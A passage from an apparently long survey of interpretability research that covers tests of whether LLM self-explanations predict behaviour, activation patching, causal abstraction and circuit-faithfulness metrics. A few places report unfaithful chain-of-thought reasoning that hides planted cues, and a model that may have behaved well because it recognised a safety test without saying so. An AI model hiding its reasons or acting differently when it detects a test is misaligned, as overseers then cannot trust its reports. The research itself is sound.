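For model A, the explanation lowers the observer's accuracy from three out of three to one out of three, a drop of 67 percentage points. For model B, it raises accuracy from one out of three to three out of three, an increase of 67 points. The test measures only whether an explanation describes how the model answers, so this one scores well for model B even though it is false in both cases.

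### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to free-form explanations from language models, but didn't ask observers to predict answers without the explanation. The observers predicted an answer only if the explanation logically implied one. The researchers discarded the other questions and then calculated two scores.

Precision is the share of the remaining questions for which the inferred answer matches the model's answer. In the table, it is 1/3 for model A and 1 for model B. The shark question counts as a match for model A, although the observer would have predicted that answer anyway.

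Generality is how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the questions.

One of their measures of similarity divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common words such as "do". "Do sharks swim?" and "Do starfish swim?" share one word out of three. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the generality is 0.67. If the explanation had been "all dolphins swim", it would have applied only to questions such as "Do spotted dolphins swim?" and "Do bottlenose dolphins swim?" These share two words out of four, which gives a generality of 0.5. (This is a property of a single explanation, unlike the generality of an explainer.)

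Observers have to fill gaps in an explanation with their own common sense. They should infer from "omnivores can use chopsticks" that the model will answer "yes" for pigs. If the model doesn't treat pigs as omnivores, it may answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but the explanation's precision still falls. Chen and colleagues accepted this because checking the model's background knowledge for every question would have taken too long.

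GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that take several steps, and chose which of two replies people would prefer. The models either reasoned before answering (chain of thought) or explained their answers afterwards (post hoc). The table gives the precision in per cent.

| Model | StrategyQA, chain of thought | StrategyQA, post hoc | Replies, chain of thought | Replies, post hoc |
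|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues considered a score of about 80% low for questions with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. In one case, GPT-4 said a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then denied that pork belly is hard to find there. Reasoning before answering did not clearly help on either task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on both, but on the second task GPT-4 was also the observer, which may have made its own answers easier to predict.

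An explanation's precision was almost unrelated to how convincing people found it (correlation 0.01). Disagreement between raters does not account for this, since two people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.39. However, each explanation's precision was estimated from only a few questions, and the resulting noise could hide a modest relationship. The finding still gives little reason to expect that training models to write explanations people like will make those explanations more predictive.

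### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit and colleagues broke each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event". Precision is the share of these points that appear in the model's new output. Three students scored GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries and another three scored its medical advice.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
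|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

In a larger experiment with GPT-4 Turbo as the scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a precision of 0.93 on summaries when it reasoned first. On medical advice, Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 all scored between 0.46 and 0.66.

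Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than decisions that depend on stored knowledge, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event, so without predictions made before reading the explanation, we cannot tell how much of the 0.81 is due to the explanation. The researchers also instructed the models to keep explanations of summaries abstract and to make the medical ones specific, so the difference in generality partly reflects the instructions.

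Medical precision may also be low because the model responds appropriately to new details. An altered question qualifies if it contains every patient detail in the explanation, even if it adds others. Limpijankit and colleagues describe a patient with chest pain during exercise who adds that they recently started taking a caffeine supplement. The model should now give different advice, but doing so lowers its precision.

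### People and AI systems as observers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured the gain directly, again on StrategyQA. They gave two AI observers explanations of answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The weaker observer gained about 30 points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15. Chain of thought and post-hoc explanations were about equally useful.

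Explanations helped people much less, raising the accuracy of 28 volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers from 61.4% to 63.4%. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The results also depended on how the researchers changed the question, with 100 predictions for each type of change.

| Type of alteration | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
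|---|---|---|
| New question from GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question from GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question from Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

The volunteers' comments partly account for the small gain. Explanations helped when they gave a rule that also covered the new question, but some distracted the reader. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

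The AI observers were poor substitutes for people in this study, agreeing with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. The AI observers could apparently also decline to predict. Without explanations, the weaker one got only 40.5% of the questions with added facts right, so part of its large gain with explanations may have come from declining less often.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, compared models' own explanations with attributions turned into sentences. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which ones influenced the answer most. A template then put the result into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following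 sentence". The table shows the gain in prediction accuracy in percentage points, counting only exact matches.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
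| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Giving the observer the most influential words as well as the most influential sentence produced a smaller gain than giving it the sentence alone. An ideal observer could have ignored the extra words, so the score depends on both the information in an explanation and how well the observer uses it.

Chain of thought may have done so well because it contains facts about the passage. In one example, the reasoning behind the original answer included the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question was when that office was founded, so the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Llama's reasoning also helped the observer predict the other two models, with an average gain of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the task rather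 than about Llama.

### Positive results from 18 models

The strongest evidence that models' explanations are informative comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five other language models as observers. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the seventh was a set of moral dilemmas. In the tables, the altered question was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. The study used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset.

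Because a good observer has less room to improve, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, so the normalised gain is 33%. The measure is undefined when the observer is already 100% accurate without the explanation, as with model A in the dolphin example, and it becomes erratic when that initial accuracy is close to 100%.

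Explanations helped for all 18 models. The raw gain was 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain was 11% to 36.5%. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more informative explanations, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the proprietary models. The average normalised gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The model spared the women both times, which no observer could have predicted from the principle it cited.

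A model that sometimes answers at random will also contradict its explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by asking two models each question many times. An observer who always predicted the most common answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

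### Training models to explain themselves

An observer's accuracy can serve as a training reward as well as a score for an explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let another language model predict their answers to altered questions. When the observer failed, the model rewrote its reasoning until the observer succeeded, with up to ten attempts. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

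In the first setting, the researchers planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and left it out of the altered question. To predict the new answer, the observer had to know whether the cue had changed the original one. The score combined the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the observer identified correctly. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about logical inference, the observer recognised 87% of the influenced answers after training, up from 12%, and false alarms stayed below 3%. Observers that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

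In the second setting, which used varied questions written by a language model, the improvement was only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew slightly, from 1.5 points to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3. On the other two, observers improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning was more informative. Subtracting observers' accuracy without the explanation distinguished these two cases.

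The models' learning was also narrow. Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and general questions. Qwen3 235B learned to disclose cues in favour of an answer, with its score rising from 34% to 72%, but its score for cues against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, an AI investigator searched a model's responses for surprising behaviour, edited the prompt in several ways, and measured how often the behaviour recurred. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

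Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B on tens of thousands of explanations from such investigations. They then tested whether the models' explanations of other behaviour helped five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effect of an edit. The explanations did not help before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest observers and made the strongest less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific causes and were often wrong.

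A test with planted opinions suggests that the smaller model, the trained Qwen3 8B, went wrong because it learned to cite the user's opinion as the reason for its answer without learning when that was true. It cited the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82% of cases where it had not. The larger model did better, citing it in 61% and 31% of those cases respectively.

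Training worked much better when the model only had to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved substantially, including on planted cues and on prompts from a new source, and came close to Opus 4.8 on new investigations. But yes-or-no answers are less useful than an explanation, because the person asking must already suspect the right cause.

### When the observer already predicts well

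Hong and Roth's stronger AI observer gained half as much as the weaker one from the same explanations. A small gain can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that the observer did not need it.

Normalising the gain only partly solves this problem. If a weak observer goes from 50% to 75% and a strong one from 80% to 90%, both have a normalised gain of 50%. But the gains don't always match. In the August study, the trained explanations helped weak observers and harmed strong ones, and adjusting for the room left to improve can't turn results with opposite signs into a single score for the explanation.

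Researchers can also choose questions that the observer finds difficult. In their second setting, Hase and Potts kept only altered questions on which the observer's own answer differed from the model's. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar check when they tested tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools helped Opus 4.8 predict the effect of edits better than it could from the conversation alone. In a version of the experiment with a reasoning model, this held even when they kept only the cases where Opus had been unsure, so easy questions alone do not explain the lack of a gain.

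The best observer for a test resembles the intended reader. If the explanation is for a bank's customers, their predictions matter more than those of Opus 4.8, and the study with volunteers suggests that an AI system's gain may not carry over to people. If it is for an automated monitor, a strong AI observer is the right choice. Plausible but wrong explanations can make such an observer's predictions worse, which matters a great deal in this case.

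### How altered questions affect the score

In the study with volunteers, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the type of alteration. Researchers who chose only one type could have found a gain of six points or a loss of two.

Mayne and colleagues criticise three common kinds of altered question. Changing one concept at a time does not test whether an explanation captures how several factors combine. Inserting random words or letting a language model edit freely can produce irrelevant or incoherent questions, such as ones with nonsensical medical records. A new question that differs too much from the original tests the model's knowledge of the world. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know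 what weight it would give for the bill.

They solve this by using real records close to the original, which keeps the questions realistic. But these records also keep the correlations between features, so an explanation that names the wrong one of two perfectly correlated features can still predict every output correctly, as the region x2 = 1 did for f = x1.

The right questions therefore depend on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues argue that users and developers should decide which altered questions they care about. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a patient's race has to change only the race in the patient's record, even if the result is an unusual record.

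### Prediction without a description of the process

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this general kind measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, rather than faithfulness to the model's inner workings. A model could produce an answer by one process, generate a reasonable rule as its explanation, and then give further answers that fit the rule without using it.

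An experiment by Mayne and colleagues shows how large this gap might be. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
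| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations from other models, which had no access to the process that produced the answer, achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore requires only a sensible reason for the answer.

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation was still more useful than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Most of the models could have gained this advantage by reading their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce none, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

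Karvonen and colleagues used a different test for privileged knowledge and did not find it. They trained two models on the same data about one of them and compared how well each predicted the effects of edits on that model. The model predicting itself had no advantage. This does not refute the earlier result, because the task was different and, as the researchers suggest, both models may still have been learning general patterns in the target's behaviour. The evidence for self-knowledge is real but small, and it may not extend beyond the kind of task Mayne and colleagues used.

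Another reply is that many users need to predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict behaviour on related inputs, which is close to the imitation standard of fidelity. On that definition, it does not matter whether the model used the rule stated in its explanation. An applicant who gets a loan by following the explanation's advice has little reason to care whether it did. The reply is weaker for an engineer who wants to repair the model, or for anyone who needs to know how it will behave in circumstances unlike those tested.

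Failure on the test is often more informative than success. If GPT-5.2 swerves after citing a principle against taking action, the principle cannot be a full account of its choices, whatever happens inside the model. Even this inference can be wrong, because the observer may have misread the explanation or the model may have answered partly at random. An accurate description can also fail the test because nobody can use it. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights determines all its outputs, but no person could predict anything by reading it.

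The test also needs an altered question that the experimenter can put to the model, and doing so reveals the model's answer without an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but defend the test as a proxy, because an explainer that fails when experiments can check it deserves less trust when they can't. As an example of a case that is harder to check, they describe a model that may have behaved well because it recognised a safety test, though its reasoning didn't mention this. No simple edit to the prompt would remove that recognition and leave everything else the same.

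## Causality inside the network

Some explanations attribute a network's behaviour to particular internal parts. Editing the prompt is a poor test of such a claim, because a new prompt changes many internal values at once. The experimenter has to change the part itself while the network runs and leave the rest of the mechanism alone.

### Removing a component

The simplest experiment is ablation, which removes a component:

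1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Run it on the same input again, but overwrite the component's activation with a fixed value, such as zero. The later layers then use that value.
3. Compare the two outputs.

If removing a component changes the output, the component affected it, but a component may contribute to the output even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a network's output is max(h1, h2), where h1 and h2 are internal units that both equal 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Tests that remove one unit at a time therefore detect no effect from either unit, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

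A change in the output can also mislead, because zero is not always a neutral value. If a unit always equals 5 and the next layer subtracts 5 from it, the unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero lowers the result by 5. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the activation with its average over a set of inputs.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher:

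1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one;
3. checks how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved;
4. repeats this for every other component of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about a location, so the swap changes neither the language nor the topic. Copying from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model stores the language of the prompt.

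The researcher can copy activations in either direction. Noising puts an activation from the run on the altered ("corrupted") prompt into the run on the original prompt, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts an activation from the original run into the corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour returns. In the table, both units are 1 in the original run and 0 in the corrupted run.

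| Experiment | max(h1, h2) | min(h1, h2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 1 |
| Original run with corrupted h1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with original h1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising h1 changes the output of min but not max, and denoising it does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes running both. Connections that matter only under noising belong to an AND gate, such as min, and those that matter only under denoising belong to an OR gate, such as max. If a connection matters under both, its effect adds to those of the others. Running both takes much less computation than testing combinations, since even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), which make 10,296 pairs.

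Corrupting or restoring one unit at a time can miss units that matter. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three units are 1, and 0 otherwise. Corrupting one unit when all three are 1 leaves the output at 1, and restoring one when all three are 0 leaves it at 0. Only tests that change two units together would reveal that the units matter.

Redundancy also occurs in real language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disrupts the usual head, and cite a finding that these backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that raises the right answer's score by 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

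Automated searches for circuits share this weakness. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that none of its three search methods identified both inputs to an OR gate in a tiny test network. Chen and colleagues point out that the smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs only one of the inputs, so one search may keep h1 and another h2.

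### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can know which components are important without knowing what they compute. Causal abstraction compares the network with a simple algorithm. The algorithm explains the network if matching interventions on both give matching outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network computes s = x + y and then adds z. To test it, a researcher chooses the activations that might hold s and performs an interchange intervention, which applies activation patching to the network and the algorithm together.

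The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 7, 9) add up to 6 and 20. The sum of the first two numbers, s, is 3 for the first input and 11 for the second. Changing s from 3 to 11 in the first calculation makes the algorithm output 11 + 3 = 14. If the chosen activations hold s, the network should also output 14 when the researcher copies them from the second run into the first. A different output suggests that they hold something else.

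| What the copied activations hold | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x alone | 9 |
| x + y + z | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It uses hypotheses about what a layer might hold, such as the three separate numbers, the sum of one of the three pairs, or the full total.

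Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The stricter formal definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires agreement for every input and every intervention. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction.

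An approximate match can hide a systematic failure. Suppose h1 and h2 are always equal, with both 1 for half of the inputs and both 0 for the rest, and a researcher believes that h1 alone determines the output. Swapping h1 between random inputs gives the predicted output 75% of the time. The swap fails exactly when it replaces a 1 with a 0, because h2, the redundant copy that the hypothesis left out, keeps the output at 1. Swapping h1 and h2 together gives the predicted output 100% of the time.

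Interchange interventions are a stronger test than probing, which trains a small model to read information from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information. To address this problem, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, trained an agent in a virtual building to report its beliefs and then use the reports. Feeding the reports back into the agent made no measurable difference, because its memory already contained the same information. The researchers then reset the memory to earlier states during training, so the report was the agent's only record of what it had learned in between. This made the reports faithful, in the sense that changing a report could change what the agent did.

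### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, known as the causal ladder. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to a language model that refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply with a harmful request.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
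|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For this successful jailbreak, what change would have caused a refusal? | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

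Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. For example, adding a direction to the activations may make a model more polite. This shows that the direction can control politeness, but not that the model uses it to represent politeness, because the direction may mix several concepts. Similarly, researchers may call a set of components the mechanism when patching has shown only that the set can change the output. In the max example, restoring either h1 or h2 restores the output.

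An intervention that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified using chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers for such overstatements and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The study assigned levels partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely, so a claim in that half may still be true, and its authors may not have intended the stronger reading.

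A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about specific activations on one prompt by rerunning the same network on that prompt, with the same random seed and one activation changed. A doctor has no equivalent test, because the same patient cannot be treated twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about specific activations on one prompt.

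Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. Setting only h1 to 0 would not have changed the output, but if h1 had been 0 because an earlier layer failed, h2 might have been 0 as well, and the output would have changed. Questions about concepts are harder still, because to find out what a model would have done if it had correctly classified a request as harmful, the researcher needs a way to change only that classification.

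### How the removal method changes the score

The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in designing this test, including whether to remove whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and at which tokens to do so. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

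The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit's score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains:

score = 100% × (circuit's logit for Mary − its logit for John) / (full model's logit for Mary − its logit for John).

The original study reported 87%. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% or below 0% with other reasonable methods. The version closest to the original hypothesis removes individual connections at specific tokens. Its median score was well over 100%, which means that, by this measure, the circuit's output favored the right name by a wider margin than the whole model's did.

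Even the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

Miller and colleagues argue that different removal methods test different tasks. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. Patching from another input leaves this information intact, so the circuit can omit the connection, but setting the connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. When the "correct" circuit was defined using the same removal method as the search,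 all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

In the same way, zero ablation suits someone who wants the GPT-2 circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while mean ablation suits someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names. This is a good reason to state the removal method as part of the claim. The difference in aims does not explain the gap between 80% and 125% above, since both figures describe the same experiment.

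### Many explanations of one small network

Fixing the test does not guarantee a single explanation. In the max example, if both units are always equal, three circuits reproduce every output: h1 alone, h2 alone, and the pair.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in a network small enough for them to check every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. An interpretation of a circuit assigns every unit a logic gate that fits its activations, and each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average.

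They also started with two candidate algorithms and mapped them onto the network. An algorithm can compute exclusive or as, for example, "at least one input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both algorithms they tested achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 such mappings.

The problem was worse in wider networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpretation.

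These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. Two circuits count as different even if only one connection differs, and exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit all four. The number of explanations did fall when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, though adding gates beyond four made little further difference. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but that part again had layers of only three units.

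### Disagreement in language models

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much circuit explanations of a real language model depend on the analyst. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and this documentation is of little use if a second analyst would write something incompatible. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. A fixed program then described each circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

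Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two statements chosen at random from these disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in the early layers, while the next most common, at 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, still left 59.4% of pairs disagreeing.

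Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the layers used by circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.1%, while for random circuits it was 38.2%. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, though perhaps not enough for an official document.

The 73.2% also includes circuits that few analysts would accept. About a third of them had only ten connections, and circuits of that size got only about half the examples right. Circuits with at least 5,000 connections always led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size.

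Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task in which the model copies the next item of a repeated sequence. The sequences used words of different frequency. In the largest model, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of their combined connections, so the model seemed to process rare and common words differently.

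To test whether connections found for only one frequency band were specialised for it, the researchers added them to the connections common to all the circuits. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the added connections were almost equally useful on all bands. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five sets of inputs recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also confirmed that the tests could detect a real difference by running them on small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

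They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this way on 82% of examples by chance. Mahale corrected for chance and found almost no agreement beyond it.

The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, changed the inputs, and used circuits that performed well. Mahale changed the search method and included many circuits that performed badly. Different circuits can therefore reflect the same mechanism, but researchers have to test whether they do.

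Such tests must also isolate the circuit strictly. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 points.

Benchmark rankings may not carry over to a new task either. A version of EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections, had the best average performance on MIB, a 2025 benchmark for these methods. But on the copying task, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the models' accuracy for the models above 160 million parameters. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size.

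### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each one helps people predict or control the model. Their example is a dispute over searching activation space for directions that pass interchange interventions. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such an intervention can activate a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model.

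A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the output is w + 2v, where w is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not, and v is always 0 in normal use. A third unit, u, copies w but has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention swaps activations only along the diagonal direction, in which u and v change equally. If the original input lacks the concept and the swapped-in value comes from an input that has it, u and v each rise by 0.5, so 2v adds 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. The reverse swap lowers the output from 1 to 0. The direction therefore passes every interchange intervention, although in normal use only w carries the concept to the output.

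Someone who only wants to switch the output on or off can use this direction. But trying to delete the concept by setting u and v to zero has no effect. Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection to the pragmatic view in general, arguing that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal.

Another reply is that competing explanations also coexist in science. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Competing circuits are often easier to tell apart. If h1 alone produced the output, removing h1 would bring the output to 0, and the same goes for h2. Neither removal does so, which leaves the explanation that either unit is enough.

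Stricter tests can therefore remove some of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, and in the max example h1 and h2 would still tie. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This filters out noise but can hide redundancy, because the vote may keep h1 and discard h2, which works just as well.

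Mahale proposes that analysts report the disagreement by listing all the defensible settings and stating what share of them leads to the chosen claim. The most common claim about GPT-2 reached only 41.1%, while the most lenient standard Mahale considered was 80%. But the share depends heavily on which settings are included. One of the four evaluation metrics accounted for 52% of the circuits in the final count, because the rule for choosing a circuit's size rejected most of the results from the other three.

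## Scalability to many features, large datasets and large models

Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. The effort such work takes depends on four quantities: the number of features in each input, the number of records to explain, the size of the target model, and the amount of explanation someone has to read. An explainer can handle growth in one and fail when another grows. Computing a gradient, for example, takes one backward pass through a network however many features the input has, but for a ten-page document it returns thousands of numbers to read.

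### The cost of exact Shapley values

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. For max, that meant four outputs. The table shows how long it takes to explain one input if each output takes a millisecond.

| Features | Outputs needed | Time for one input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 milliseconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
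| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |

Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than 20 features. The times above assume a single fixed baseline. With a background of 100 records instead, each subset needs 100 outputs, so the calculation takes 29 hours for 20 features.

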